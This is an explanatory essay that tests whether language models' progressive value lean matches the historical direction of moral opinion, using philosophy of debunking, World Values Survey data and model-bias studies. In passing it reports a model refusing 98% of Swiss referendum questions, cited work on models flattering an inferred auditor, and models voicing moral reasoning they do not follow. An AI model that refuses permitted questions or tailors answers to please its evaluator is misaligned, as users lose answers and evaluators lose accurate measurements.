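# Do the values of language models match the historical direction of moral progress?

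## The claim that model values follow moral progress

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, tend to answer questions about abortion, taxes, immigration and the treatment of animals as educated, secular, progressive Westerners do. Most researchers who measure this tendency call it a bias. A moral realist, someone who thinks that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks, could instead see it as a sign of moral progress. Moral opinion has been moving in a liberal direction for centuries, perhaps because that direction is correct, and the models may be further along in it.

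Some versions of the claim are more careful than others. *LLMs Will Probably Lean Left Regardless of Who's Right*, an essay in the investor newsletter Capital Gains, reports a popular hypothesis that models give progressive answers because they are intelligent enough to find the right ones. The essay itself attributes the lean to who writes and how much they write. Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) gave political questionnaires to seven commercial models and found most of them left of centre. In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, they concluded that the lean is "not an error to be corrected". *Against Coercion* (2026) considers future AI. It argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree on them, and an AI that was a genuine moral agent would adopt them whether or not its designers wanted that.

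This defence of today's models works only if their values lean in the direction opinion has been moving. Whether they do is a factual question, and the answer may differ by issue.

### Where a model's values come from

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run an enormous amount of writing through it, for current models a sizable share of the internet, and adjust its billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* describes the resulting model as a statistical representation of language. Developers don't enter moral opinions directly at this stage, but the writing is full of them, and the people who wrote it are not a random sample of humanity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that mostly English text can push a model towards the values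 of Western, educated, rich societies, and that the push may persist in other languages.

Developers then shape how the model answers through post-training, which usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of requests paired with good responses. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. To see which stage sets a model's values, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models value-laden questions at many points during training and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers as support, neutral or oppose. They found that supervised fine-tuning mostly set the models' values. Its effect varied with the dataset, even when the data wasn't meant to teach a view on the topic in question. When one small Llama model was fine-tuned on a collection of real chatbot conversations,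 its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. When the same model was instead fine-tuned on a synthetic set of everyday tasks, that probability hardly changed, but the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

Some developers also set values on purpose. Anthropic trains its model Claude with a written constitution, and the Prindle Institute's *Three Moral Puzzles in Claude’s Constitution* quotes the company's hope that Claude will be "a genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". Few people would object to that aim, but someone has to decide what such an agent would say about immigration, and that decision is likely to reflect the place and time in which the person lives.

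It is unclear how much post-training adds to a model's political lean. Neuman and colleagues used a dozen scales to compare one Llama model before and after fine-tuning, and found the fine-tuned version 11% more liberal on average. A single scale, on sexism, accounts for most of that difference, and without it the average falls to about 3%.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) asked models to answer survey questions as a "typical person" and placed the answers on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which arranges the world's societies by their survey responses. The answers fell in the map's Catholic Europe region.

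### The debunking argument

A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because whatever produced it does not respond to the truth. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that she once took a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief is true, since one species grows wild in the north-west, but she has lost her reason for holding it, because the pill would have produced it even if Australia had no baobabs.

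SIUE's *Debunking Arguments*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, breaks the reasoning into steps:

1. Some process explains why people hold the belief.
2. That process does not track whether the belief is true.
3. A belief that people hold because of such a process is unjustified.

These steps depend on the assumption that the belief is true or false regardless of anyone's reasons for holding it. Dale and Saad observe that nobody can debunk etiquette this way, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are. So the argument is a problem for moral realists in particular.

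The process philosophers discuss most is evolution. In a 2006 paper on what she calls a Darwinian dilemma, Sharon Street argues that natural selection has deeply influenced human values, and that realists have no good account of how it could have steered those values towards independent moral truths. For language models, culture is the closer parallel. The philosopher Katia Vavova, who writes on what she calls irrelevant influences, gives the example of a woman whose birth in San Francisco may have influenced her beliefs about gay rights but has no bearing on whether they are true. Moral views vary enormously between societies, so absorbing the views of one's own society cannot in general be a reliable way to find moral truth. Replying that one's own society happens to have the right views does not help, because that reply relies on the beliefs in question.

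A language model gives the moral answers it does because certain people wrote most of its training text and certain companies chose its fine-tuning data. The same program trained on the writings of tenth-century Córdoba would give different answers, just as fluently. This raises the question of whether a person who hears a model's answer has gained any evidence about right and wrong, and the question arises even if models have no beliefs.

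### The realist reply

*A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016) defends human moral beliefs against the debunking argument. Huemer is a moral realist in the full sense that Koon (2021) spells out in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*. On this view, moral sentences mean what they appear to mean, they express beliefs, some of them are true, and their truth does not depend on minds or language. Huemer thinks the true ones are, roughly, the liberal ones. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that recognises the moral equality of persons, promotes respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. By this standard, he writes, "nearly every ethicist today is a liberal".

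His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Over centuries, and in nearly every society, moral opinion has shifted on many separate issues, among them slavery, torture and women's suffrage.
2. The shifts fit together. All of them go towards broad liberalism.
3. If moral beliefs came only from genes, emotions and arbitrary custom, so long, wide and coherent a shift would be a huge coincidence.
4. If people have some fallible ability to grasp moral truths, their moral beliefs should slowly become more accurate, and societies should converge, as they have on the causes of disease.
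5. If broad liberalism is also roughly correct, the convergence should be on liberal values, which is what has happened.
6. So the best explanation of the shift is that broad liberalism is roughly correct.

This is an inference to the best explanation, and Huemer acknowledges that it fails if someone finds a better one. The third premise is the most vulnerable, since critics can propose that a single non-moral cause, such as growing wealth, explains all the changes.

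Moral realists must also say how moral facts could explain anything, since injustice does not physically cause events. Huemer answers that an explanation can work by making an event predictable. If moral beliefs tend to grow more accurate, if slavery is gravely unjust, and if people tend to abolish what they regard as gravely unjust, then one could expect abolition sooner or later. A sceptic will ask how people could reliably detect facts that cause nothing. Huemer replies that mathematical facts cause nothing either, yet people know many of them. The comparison shows that the problem is not unique to moral realism, but does not solve it.

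The part of Huemer's paper most relevant to machines is about knowledge learned from others. Huemer knows that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, though he has never examined the evidence and could not say how anyone calculated the figure. He learned it from his culture. In most cultures in history, trusting the local experts on this question would have badly misled him. He argues that his belief still counts as knowledge because his culture reached the figure by a reliable method. He thinks the same holds for the belief that slavery is wrong. If a reliable process produced that belief in the culture, then people who simply absorb it know that slavery is wrong, even though they didn't work it out themselves.

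### The extra premise that models need

The reply seems to extend to language models, which are an extreme case of learning at second hand, but it needs the further premise that a model's skew points in the direction moral opinion has been moving.

Huemer's argument supports the values on which opinion has converged, such as the wrongness of slavery, and models and the public share those values. A skew is a difference between a model's answers and public opinion, so it appears where opinion has not converged. To defend a skew, one has to claim that the model already holds the views the public would reach if the trend continued. Huemer's realism does not justify that claim in general. He allows that only a small minority of moral beliefs may amount to knowledge, and that culture and genes account for much of the rest. Some of an educated Westerner's opinions in 2026 will belong to the long-term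 trend and others will be merely fashionable, and a model trained on that person's writing picks up both.

The claim that model values follow moral progress may be false on some issues because those values skew against the historical trend, and on others because there is no trend to follow.

### Three meanings of "liberal"

The word "liberal" has at least three meanings here, so the premise can easily seem obviously true. Huemer's broad sense covers most of the political spectrum in a modern democracy. In American politics, "liberal" refers to the left, which favors more gun control, more social spending, and easier access to abortion. The third sense is the free-market one. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* uses "classical liberal" for the economic thinking of the Republican Party's business wing, and European usage is often closer to this sense than to the American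 one.

Consider this argument:

> Language models are liberal. Liberalism has been gaining ground for centuries. Therefore language models are ahead of the public.

The first sentence is true if "liberal" means the American left, and the second is plausible if the word has Huemer's broad sense. The conclusion does not follow, because no single meaning of "liberal" makes both sentences safe to assert.

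Neuman and colleagues come close to making this slide. They tested models on positions of the American left, such as those on gun control and progressive taxation, and they attribute the result to training on "democratic, rights-focused discourse". They also draw a comparison with John Rawls, the American philosopher who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. But people who care about rights can disagree about taxes. *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, a study of how well models understand political philosophy, uses Rawls to represent egalitarian liberalism and pairs him with the libertarian Robert Nozick. Nozick also cared deeply about individual rights, and he thought that taxing some people to benefit others violated them. Both men were liberals in Huemer's sense, so if models side with Rawls on taxation, the spread of broad liberalism does not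 explain why.

### Skew, position and direction

Some definitions help to keep the factual question apart from the vocabulary. *Skew* is the difference between a model's answers and the opinion of a stated human population, issue by issue. The population has to be stated because a model can have a large skew relative to all American adults and almost none relative to American graduates. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, make a related comparison between two groups. They take survey questions on which the groups' majorities disagree, count how often the model gives each majority's answer, and compute

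*agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)*.

A score of 0.5 means that the model is equally close to both. The score compares the model only with people living now, so it gives no information about history.

Comparing a model with historical opinion requires two more terms. A *position match* means that the model's answers are close to those of a population at a given date. A *direction match* means that the model differs from present opinion in the direction opinion has been moving.

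Suppose 30% of a country agreed with some statement in 1990 and 50% agree today. A model that agrees 70% of the time has a skew of 20 points and is a direction match, because agreement has been rising. A model that agrees 50% of the time is a position match with the present and has no skew to defend or debunk. A model that agrees 30% of the time is a position match with 1990 and has a skew against the trend. The realist reply can support only the first model's skew, and only if the rise since 1990 is part of a longer trend.

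### Trend, class and fashion

Most of the difficulty is in that last condition. A *trend-tracking value* matches the direction of a change that lasts many decades and spreads across classes and countries. Religious toleration is a familiar example. In 1689 John Locke argued against persecuting people of other faiths, but he excluded atheists because he thought an oath could not bind them. Later generations extended toleration to atheists as well.

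A *class-specific value* is one that a single social group holds and that doesn't spread lastingly beyond it. For a very long time, gentlemen and officers had a duty to answer an insult with a duel, but farmers never did. The duty was serious enough that in 1804 the sitting American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some disparaging remarks. In language models, the class-specific values to look for are those of the university-educated.

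A *fashion-specific value* rises and falls within about a generation. Capital Gains notes that someone who first went online in the late 1990s could learn from *Wired* that all the smart people were vaguely libertarian optimists about technology. Those people also had modems and good jobs, so an opinion can be specific to both a class and a period.

It is hard to tell from a single year's data whether educated people are the first to adopt views that everyone will come to hold, or just have views of their own. Capital Gains cites figures in which 5% of American voters without a high-school education hold consistently liberal views, against 24% of college graduates and 31% of people with postgraduate degrees. We would expect numbers like these in either case.

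Even if a model's values match the direction of the trend, they can do so without following it. A value follows the trend only if it depends on whatever drives the trend, so that a different driver would have led to a different value. Capital Gains suggests another cause for the match. People who want a change have to write out what they want and argue for it, while people who are content with things as they are can leave the subject alone. Text therefore over-represents proposals for change, both good and bad. A model that absorbed this imbalance would favor every reform that later succeeded, but it would also favor the ones that deserved to fail.

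Post-training gives more reason to doubt that model values follow moral progress. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on survey answers, varying the share that followed the Democratic majority from none to all. The copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and the procedure worked equally well in either direction. A model's fluent moral reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) proposes that models practise "moral ventriloquism", in which alignment training gives them the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally leads to it. As evidence, it reports that some models gave high-minded justifications for choices that fitted a much less developed stage of moral thinking.

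A model's values could be reliable even if it copied them from people. A schoolchild who repeats the age of the Earth is also copying, but the answer is reliable because geologists worked it out. A model's answer about immigration or animals could be reliable in the same way if the people who wrote its training text and chose its fine-tuning data reached their views by a process that tends towards the truth. If they mostly picked up those views from one another, the model's agreement with them would add no evidence that the views are right.

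## What has changed in moral opinion, and what has not

A model's skew can match a historical trend only on issues that have one. Huemer argues for a single liberal trend across killing and war, torture and execution, slavery, racism and sexism, democracy, and decolonization. His evidence covers both what people did and what they thought was right. The evidence about beliefs matters more for a comparison with language models, because models produce opinions.

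### Practice and belief in Huemer's evidence

The figures on violence mostly measure what people did rather than what they believed. *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* cites estimates that 10 to 30% of all deaths in primitive societies were killings by other people, and that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. A murder rate can fall because people disapprove of killing more or because policing improves, and Huemer allows for many causes. His evidence about belief is less exact. Alexander and Peter became "the Great" by conquering their neighbours, and Huemer thinks people today would more likely revile such rulers as criminals. As late as 1891, the American historian Henry Adams wrote that war might "purify as well as debase".

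Laws are a better guide to belief. Medieval courts could execute people for gossiping or stealing cabbages, and interrogators tortured suspected witches into naming others, whom they could then torture too. Over the past four centuries, governments throughout Europe and in most of the world have abolished torture. Some still practise it, but they usually deny it or call it something else, which they would have little reason to do if the public approved.

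Aristotle described the just acquisition of slaves as a kind of hunting or war. Today no country permits slavery, although Hopster (2019) notes in *Explaining historical moral convergence* that the practice is still widespread. Belief can also lag behind the law. Abraham Lincoln freed most American slaves to help win a war, and the country kept severely racist laws until the 1960s. Huemer recounts the Lincoln story but argues that local causes like this cannot explain why every other country abolished slavery too.

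The evidence on women and race is more recent. Women began to get the vote in large numbers around 1920. Opinion on race has changed at least in what people will say in public. Huemer observes that a politician who proposed bringing back segregated drinking fountains would now immediately lose his career.

The spread of democracy and decolonization are weaker evidence of changes in moral belief. Huemer notes that by modern standards there were no genuine democracies in 1800, and that about half of all countries were democratic by 2010. But West Germany and Japan became democracies after losing a war. He also argues that the British let their colonies go because, far more than earlier conquerors, they had "a conscience". That may be true, but Britain also came out of the Second World War deep in debt, which may have contributed.

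*Contra Huemer On Morals*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, has a good example of practice differing from belief. One character says that Mao had more liberal values than the Yongle Emperor, who ruled China in the early fifteenth century, because Mao at least claimed that killing was a regrettable necessity on the way to freedom. The other finds this an odd distinction to insist on, given how many people Mao killed. The distinction does not work as a defence of Mao, but it is the right one for comparing people with language models, because a model's answers correspond to the values people profess.

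### Issues that moved the other way

Huemer writes that it is "difficult to think of any issue" on which attitudes have become less liberal. Part of the difficulty is that people judge past changes by their current opinions, so they would probably have approved of most changes whichever way opinion had moved. Huemer's broad definition of liberalism partly addresses this problem because it provides a standard more general than any one issue. The standard is less helpful on issues such as abortion, where both sides appeal to it.

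Moral progress has reversed in some centuries. Slavery had largely died out in north-western Europe by the end of the Middle Ages, but merchants from the same region later ran much of the Atlantic slave trade. Most of Europe's witch trials took place after 1500, so someone looking back from 1600 would have seen the torture of suspected witches become more common.

Hopster says that commitments to human equality have waxed and waned over the millennia, and that the appearance of a steady trend comes partly from selection bias and a Western perspective. He still accepts that there has been a general shift, which sped up over the last two centuries and appears across different societies and issues. He also accepts that a moral realist can explain the exceptions by saying that some cultures may have become more biased at certain times. That explanation is reasonable for a few local reversals,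 but if realists used it for every reversal, no possible history could count against their theory.

### The view from 1750

Alexander's dialogue raises a harder case, colonialism. Around 1450, Western countries went from barely colonizing at all to colonizing constantly, and they continued for about five hundred years. One character asks whether Huemer, had he lived in 1750, would have concluded that history tends towards colonialism and declared it an objective moral truth. The other answers that emancipation, free speech, decolonization, women's rights and democracy all go in roughly the same moral direction.

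A realist can also reply that the main change after 1450 was in ships. Huemer says that people through most of history honoured rulers who conquered foreigners, so the Europeans of 1750 were acting on an old belief with new means. Someone extrapolating from their conquests would have been extrapolating a practice, not a new moral opinion that a theory of moral knowledge would have to explain. Huemer also points out that approval of conquest looks like a product of bias, because people tend to think it good when their own society conquers others and bad when another society conquers theirs. The rejection of empire, by contrast, is a view that both former rulers and former subjects can accept.

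This answer seems right about conquest. But if the growth of colonialism is poor evidence about belief, then so are falling murder rates and the spread of elected governments, and Huemer has to give up some of his most impressive numbers. The answer works less well for slavery. By 1750 colonial legislators had spent about a century writing racial slavery into law, and its defenders had developed doctrines of racial inferiority to justify it. This was an illiberal change in belief, so a careful observer in 1750 could not easily have seen which way opinion on slavery would go. Someone extrapolating from 2026 may be in the same position on other issues.

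### Starting earlier

Huemer says the trend has been going on for millennia. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, defends an account that starts much earlier, when dominant males ruled the earliest human bands, much as they do among chimpanzees. A couple of hundred thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers overthrew them and set up strongly egalitarian norms, at least among adult men. Farming then brought hierarchy back, and farming societies destroyed or absorbed the foragers they met. If this is right, the modern trend is partly a return to the egalitarian norms of hunter-gatherers.

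The result also depends on the issue. Equality has risen since the first farming states, but it has only partly recovered from a fall that lasted thousands of years and began after the foragers who preceded them. Violence may not have followed the same path, since Huemer's high death rates come from prehistoric and other small-scale societies, and Cofnas agrees that egalitarian foragers were often violent towards outsiders. Cofnas admits that almost any theory about such a remote past is controversial. But Huemer's own dates already suggest that the trend is fairly short on most issues: about four centuries for torture, two for slavery and one for women's suffrage.

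### The cultural map

Surveys provide direct evidence of what people have believed in recent decades. The World Values Survey has asked samples of adults around the world many of the same questions since 1981, in rounds called survey waves. Its founder, the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, looked for a few underlying dimensions that would explain why answers varied between countries. According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), two dimensions accounted for over half the variation in more than twenty measures of basic values, on subjects from politics to sexual behaviour. When researchers repeated the analysis on later data with 23 additional countries, they found the same two dimensions.

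The Inglehart-Welzel map places countries on two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Countries near the traditional end put more weight on religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which emphasize tolerance, gender equality, participation and quality of life.

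The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes a general movement from the lower left of the map to the upper right as populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived, and calls this "an emancipatory moral progression". *Emancipating Sexuality* reports that emancipative values, which favour individual freedom over obedience to the group, rose across the survey's first five waves, from 1981 to 2008, and kept rising in the sixth.

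The word "progression" implies more than a map can show. A society can move up the vertical axis without becoming more liberal in Huemer's sense. His definition does not mention religion, and some communist states had very secular populations but little respect for individual dignity. The horizontal axis is closer to his definition.

### Divergence between countries

If Huemer's argument is right, societies will converge. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) tested whether they have in *Worldwide divergence of values*, using answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they put every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculated how widely the countries were spread in each survey wave. Countries moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions.

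The spread of opinion between countries grew most on questions about individual freedom. From the first survey wave to the last, it increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. On the seven questions where countries diverged most, average opinion became steadily more liberal in Europe, the Americas and Oceania but changed little in Asia and Africa.

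Opinion in different countries can diverge even when it moves in the same direction. Between 2000 and 2020, average income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. Over the same period, the average rating of how justifiable homosexuality is rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half. Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions on obedience in children. The share of people who named it as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

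These results are worse for Huemer's claim about convergence than for his claim about direction. The economist Robin Hanson had already separated the two in his Overcoming Bias post *Testing Moral Progress*, objecting that "what we've seen is change, not convergence". A realist can reply that forty years is a short time, since Huemer expects convergence over centuries or millennia, and that countries changing at different speeds will drift apart before the slower ones catch up. The reply would be stronger if Asia and Africa were clearly moving on the questions where opinion has split most.

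The choice of dates matters in this period too. Values diverged mostly during the first five survey waves, after which the divergence levelled off. In 33 countries with three decades of data, Jackson and Medvedev found that values were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but found no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. They acknowledge that the pattern may be specific to the decades after decolonization and the Cold War.

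### Countries that turned back

An average drift can hide a lot of wandering. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, traced the paths of 40 countries across the map from about 1999 to 2023. For each one they calculated

*straightness = distance from first position to last ÷ total distance travelled*.

A country that never changed direction scores 1, and a country that ended up back where it began scores 0. A path counted as a reversal if it scored below 0.5 even after allowing for sampling error, included a sharp turn, and also bent on a second, separately constructed measure of values. Six countries qualified: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Ten others followed a fairly straight path, and four hardly moved. For the remaining twenty, including the United States and China, the shape of the path was unclear from the data.

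Nearly all 40 countries nevertheless finished closer to the secular and self-expression ends than they started. This is slightly at odds with the flat trends Jackson and Medvedev found for Asia and Africa, but the two studies cover different countries and dates, and the map also uses questions on topics such as religious faith and national pride. An earlier start date would have added more reversals, because several former Soviet republics moved back towards traditional and survival values when their economies collapsed in the early 1990s.

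### Democracy and liberal attitudes in 2025 and 2026

Huemer, using data that ended in 2010, wrote that democracy appeared "poised to take over the globe". *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) tracks an index that combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on executive power. By the end of 2025, the world average had fallen on every version of the index in the report, but the size of the fall depends on how much weight each country gets.

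| Weight given to each country | World average in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Equal | Back to the level of 1995 |
| By territory | Back to the level of 1989 |
| By population | Back to the level of 1978 |
| By size of economy | Lowest in more than 50 years |

If every country counts equally, the average peaked in 2012 and has fallen 10% since, though it is still higher than in 1975. Weighted by population, the average peaked in 2003 and has fallen 30% since.

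Nord and colleagues classify 92 countries, home to 74% of the world's people, as autocracies and 87 as democracies. In 2025, 44 countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic. Freedom of expression was getting worse in 44 countries and torture in 33, so some countries are also moving backward on other items on Huemer's list.

These figures are again evidence about practice. A government can jail its critics without persuading anyone that critics belong in jail, and a realist who discounts colonialism as only a practice may discount them in the same way. It is harder to say whether attitudes have followed. The comparisons above stop at the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, which dates its eighth to 2024–2026. But Daryani and colleagues cite earlier work finding that rising self-expression values had provoked a traditionalist backlash in several advanced democracies.

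### Which parts of the direction are firm

The most firmly established change in moral opinion is the rejection of slavery, judicial torture, wars of conquest, and laws that rank people by race or sex. Hardly anyone in rich or poor countries now defends these in public, and even governments that seize territory usually say they are defending or liberating someone.

People in Europe, the Americas and Oceania have become more accepting of homosexuality and divorce since the 1980s. That is well established, but whether the trend is worldwide is disputed. A model that is more permissive on divorce than the Australian public matches the direction of change in Australia. In Pakistan, opinion on divorce has barely moved, from 0.10 to 0.15, and a model that rated obedience in children as less important than Pakistanis do would go against the trend there.

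Support for democracy belongs with the disputed parts for now, because democratic institutions are in retreat and the survey data on belief in democracy are a few years old. The map shows no direction for taxes or the treatment of animals, because none of its ten questions is about them.

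## How language models' values differ from public opinion

Researchers have compared models' answers with people's many times since 2023, and they usually report that models lean left. The lean is stronger on some subjects than others, and it can shrink, vanish or reverse when researchers ask the questions differently.

### The 2023 baseline

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Instead of collecting one answer per question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option. This gave them a spread of opinion to set beside the spread among real respondents. They then worked out how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the people's, a quantity called the Wasserstein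 distance, and turned it into a score:

*alignment = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)*

The score is averaged over all the questions and is 1 if the two distributions of answers are identical. It accounts for the order of the options, so if everyone in a poll answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" scores higher than one that answers "not at all".

The opinions of models that had only learned to predict text came closest to those of moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. Models that OpenAI had trained further on feedback from paid raters, an early kind of preference optimization, came closest to liberal, well-educated, well-paid and nonreligious people. These groups resemble the raters described in OpenAI's own research, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. AI21's feedback-trained model showed no such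 shift, so human feedback does not always make a model's answers more liberal.

The scores of two OpenAI models show what changed:

| Group of Americans | davinci (text prediction only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

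The feedback-trained model resembled liberals less than the other model did, and it resembled conservatives even less. Real liberals disagree with one another, but this model put more than 99% of its probability on a single option for most questions, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

### Partisan questions in 2026

Newer models lean the same way. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) made a similar comparison with six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model was closer to Democratic-leaning respondents than to Republican-leaning ones on only 57 to 63% of 1,540 Pew questions, but on 75 to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. The human answers date from 2017 to 2021, so part of the gap may be due to changes in public opinion since then.

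*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play instead of a survey. It tested eight models in 20 scenarios, on subjects such as sanctuary cities and a halfway house in the neighbourhood, with the pressure to take a side increasing over four stages. Three judge models graded each reply on ten traits, and the grades were combined into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −7.8, but its score varied so much between scenarios that the average is not clearly different from zero. The paper also gives −17.8 and −22.7 for Grok elsewhere.

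Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced reply, which scored +15.5, so zero is not the middle of this scale. Relative to that reply, the seven models are 9 to 23 points to the left and Grok is about 23 points to the right.

The scoring also counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one. A chatbot trained to weigh both sides therefore scores as more left-wing for doing so, whatever it concludes. Claude had the highest score for nuance and the lowest for certainty, and Grok had the reverse, so some of the gap between them comes from tone.

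### Religion, authority and self-expression

Models also lean to one side on questions that have little to do with political parties. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 everyday chatbot requests and several replies to each. Most sets included replies from opposite ends of one of the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. For instance, a traditional reply to a person struggling with a loss might offer the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time. The researchers asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India which replies they preferred, and had 21 models write their own replies to the requests.

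People's choices centred on the balanced replies but varied widely within every country. The models' English replies fell almost entirely in the quarter of the map that combines secular-rational and self-expression values, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some models' replies shifted towards traditional and survival values.

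A preference about chatbot replies is not quite a moral opinion, since a devout person may still want secular help planning a trip. But the models in this study answered ordinary requests in free text, so multiple-choice questions can't explain their lean.

Telling a model whose values to imitate only partly works. When *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* had models answer as the average person from a given country, their answers moved towards that country's position on the map but did not reach it.

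*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 224 invented dilemmas about the same two axes, and also gave 11 of the models a Russian version. The ranking of the models stayed much the same across languages, topics and roles, but their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. No people answered the dilemmas, so the study compares the models with one another but not with the public.

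### The Swiss questionnaire

Swiss citizens vote on federal laws several times a year, so researchers can compare a model's answers to general political questions with its answers on actual proposals. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) makes this comparison.

The general questions came from Smartvote, a 75-question online questionnaire that helps Swiss voters find candidates who agree with them. One question asks whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler left out eight questions about budgets and compared the answers of 66 models with those of 184 members of the lower house of parliament.

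The models generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Of the 66 models, 37 departed from this pattern in some way, most often by agreeing most with the Green Liberals, a centrist environmental party. On the main left-right axis, the models differed less from one another than members of the same party did in four of the six parties. Barmettler found no difference between Chinese and Western models, or between open and closed ones.

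The models leaned left in nine of 13 policy areas. They showed no significant lean on democracy and media, security, foreign policy or ethics. The test had only about five questions per area, so it could have missed a small lean. It compared the models with politicians, so a model that matches parliament on ethics may still differ from the Swiss public.

### The Swiss referenda

Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official voter booklets for 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer Yes or No. The main comparison used the booklets' short German summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of the time, which left eight usable models.

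The left-wing lean disappeared on these proposals. Compared with the questionnaire, agreement fell by 37 percentage points with the Social Democrats and 33 with the Greens, but by only 6 with the centre-right FDP. Five of the eight models now agreed most with the Centre, a party descended from the Christian Democrats. Claude still agreed most with the Green Liberals.

Some of the overall drop comes from replacing a four-point scale with Yes or No, though Barmettler argues that this could not reverse the order of the parties. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its position on the referenda, but eight models are very few for such a test.

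Grok and Mistral rejected most proposals, both progressive and conservative. Grok answered Yes to three of the 48 proposals and Mistral to eight. Of the 23 proposals Barmettler classed as progressive, Grok answered No to 91% and Mistral to 78%. Of the 17 classed as conservative, Grok answered No to 94% and Mistral to 88%. Testing Grok only on the progressive proposals would have made it look conservative.

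Barmettler's main explanation is that the questionnaire asks about principles, while a referendum presents a particular bill with its costs. Left-wing parties recommend change more often than others, so a model that becomes cautious about specific bills will move away from those parties without becoming right-wing. This explanation fits Grok and Mistral well, but the other six models less well, because they answered Yes to 45 to 65% of the proposals.

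Another possibility is that the models had seen the vote results. GPT-5.4 matched the popular vote on 47 of the 48 proposals, which is high enough to suggest that it remembered the results. Barmettler replies that remembering a result does not determine which party a model agrees with. But centrist parties are often on the winning side in Switzerland, so a model that repeated the results it remembered would look centrist.

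The best evidence against this comes from votes held after a model's release. Cohere's Command A model matched 80% of results from before its release and 75% of those from after, while Llama 4 Maverick matched 75% before and 62.5% after. Neither drop is statistically significant, but with only eight later votes for each model, a real drop would have been hard to detect.

A model's measured skew therefore depends on whom it is compared with and what it is asked. These models are left of centre compared with Swiss politicians on general questions, but GPT-5.4 has almost no skew compared with Swiss voters on actual laws. Both findings can be true, and people often show a similar difference, since a voter may like a principle but reject the bill that applies it.

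The questionnaire is more useful for comparing models' values with the history of moral opinion, because the surveys that record that history also consist mostly of general questions. However, it doesn't show what a model would recommend in a particular case.

### Forced choices and reversed wording

Most of these tests require a definite answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, but also let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Depending on the model, between 48% and 100% of the answers were one of these two. A test that offered only the two values would have recorded all of those answers as preferences.

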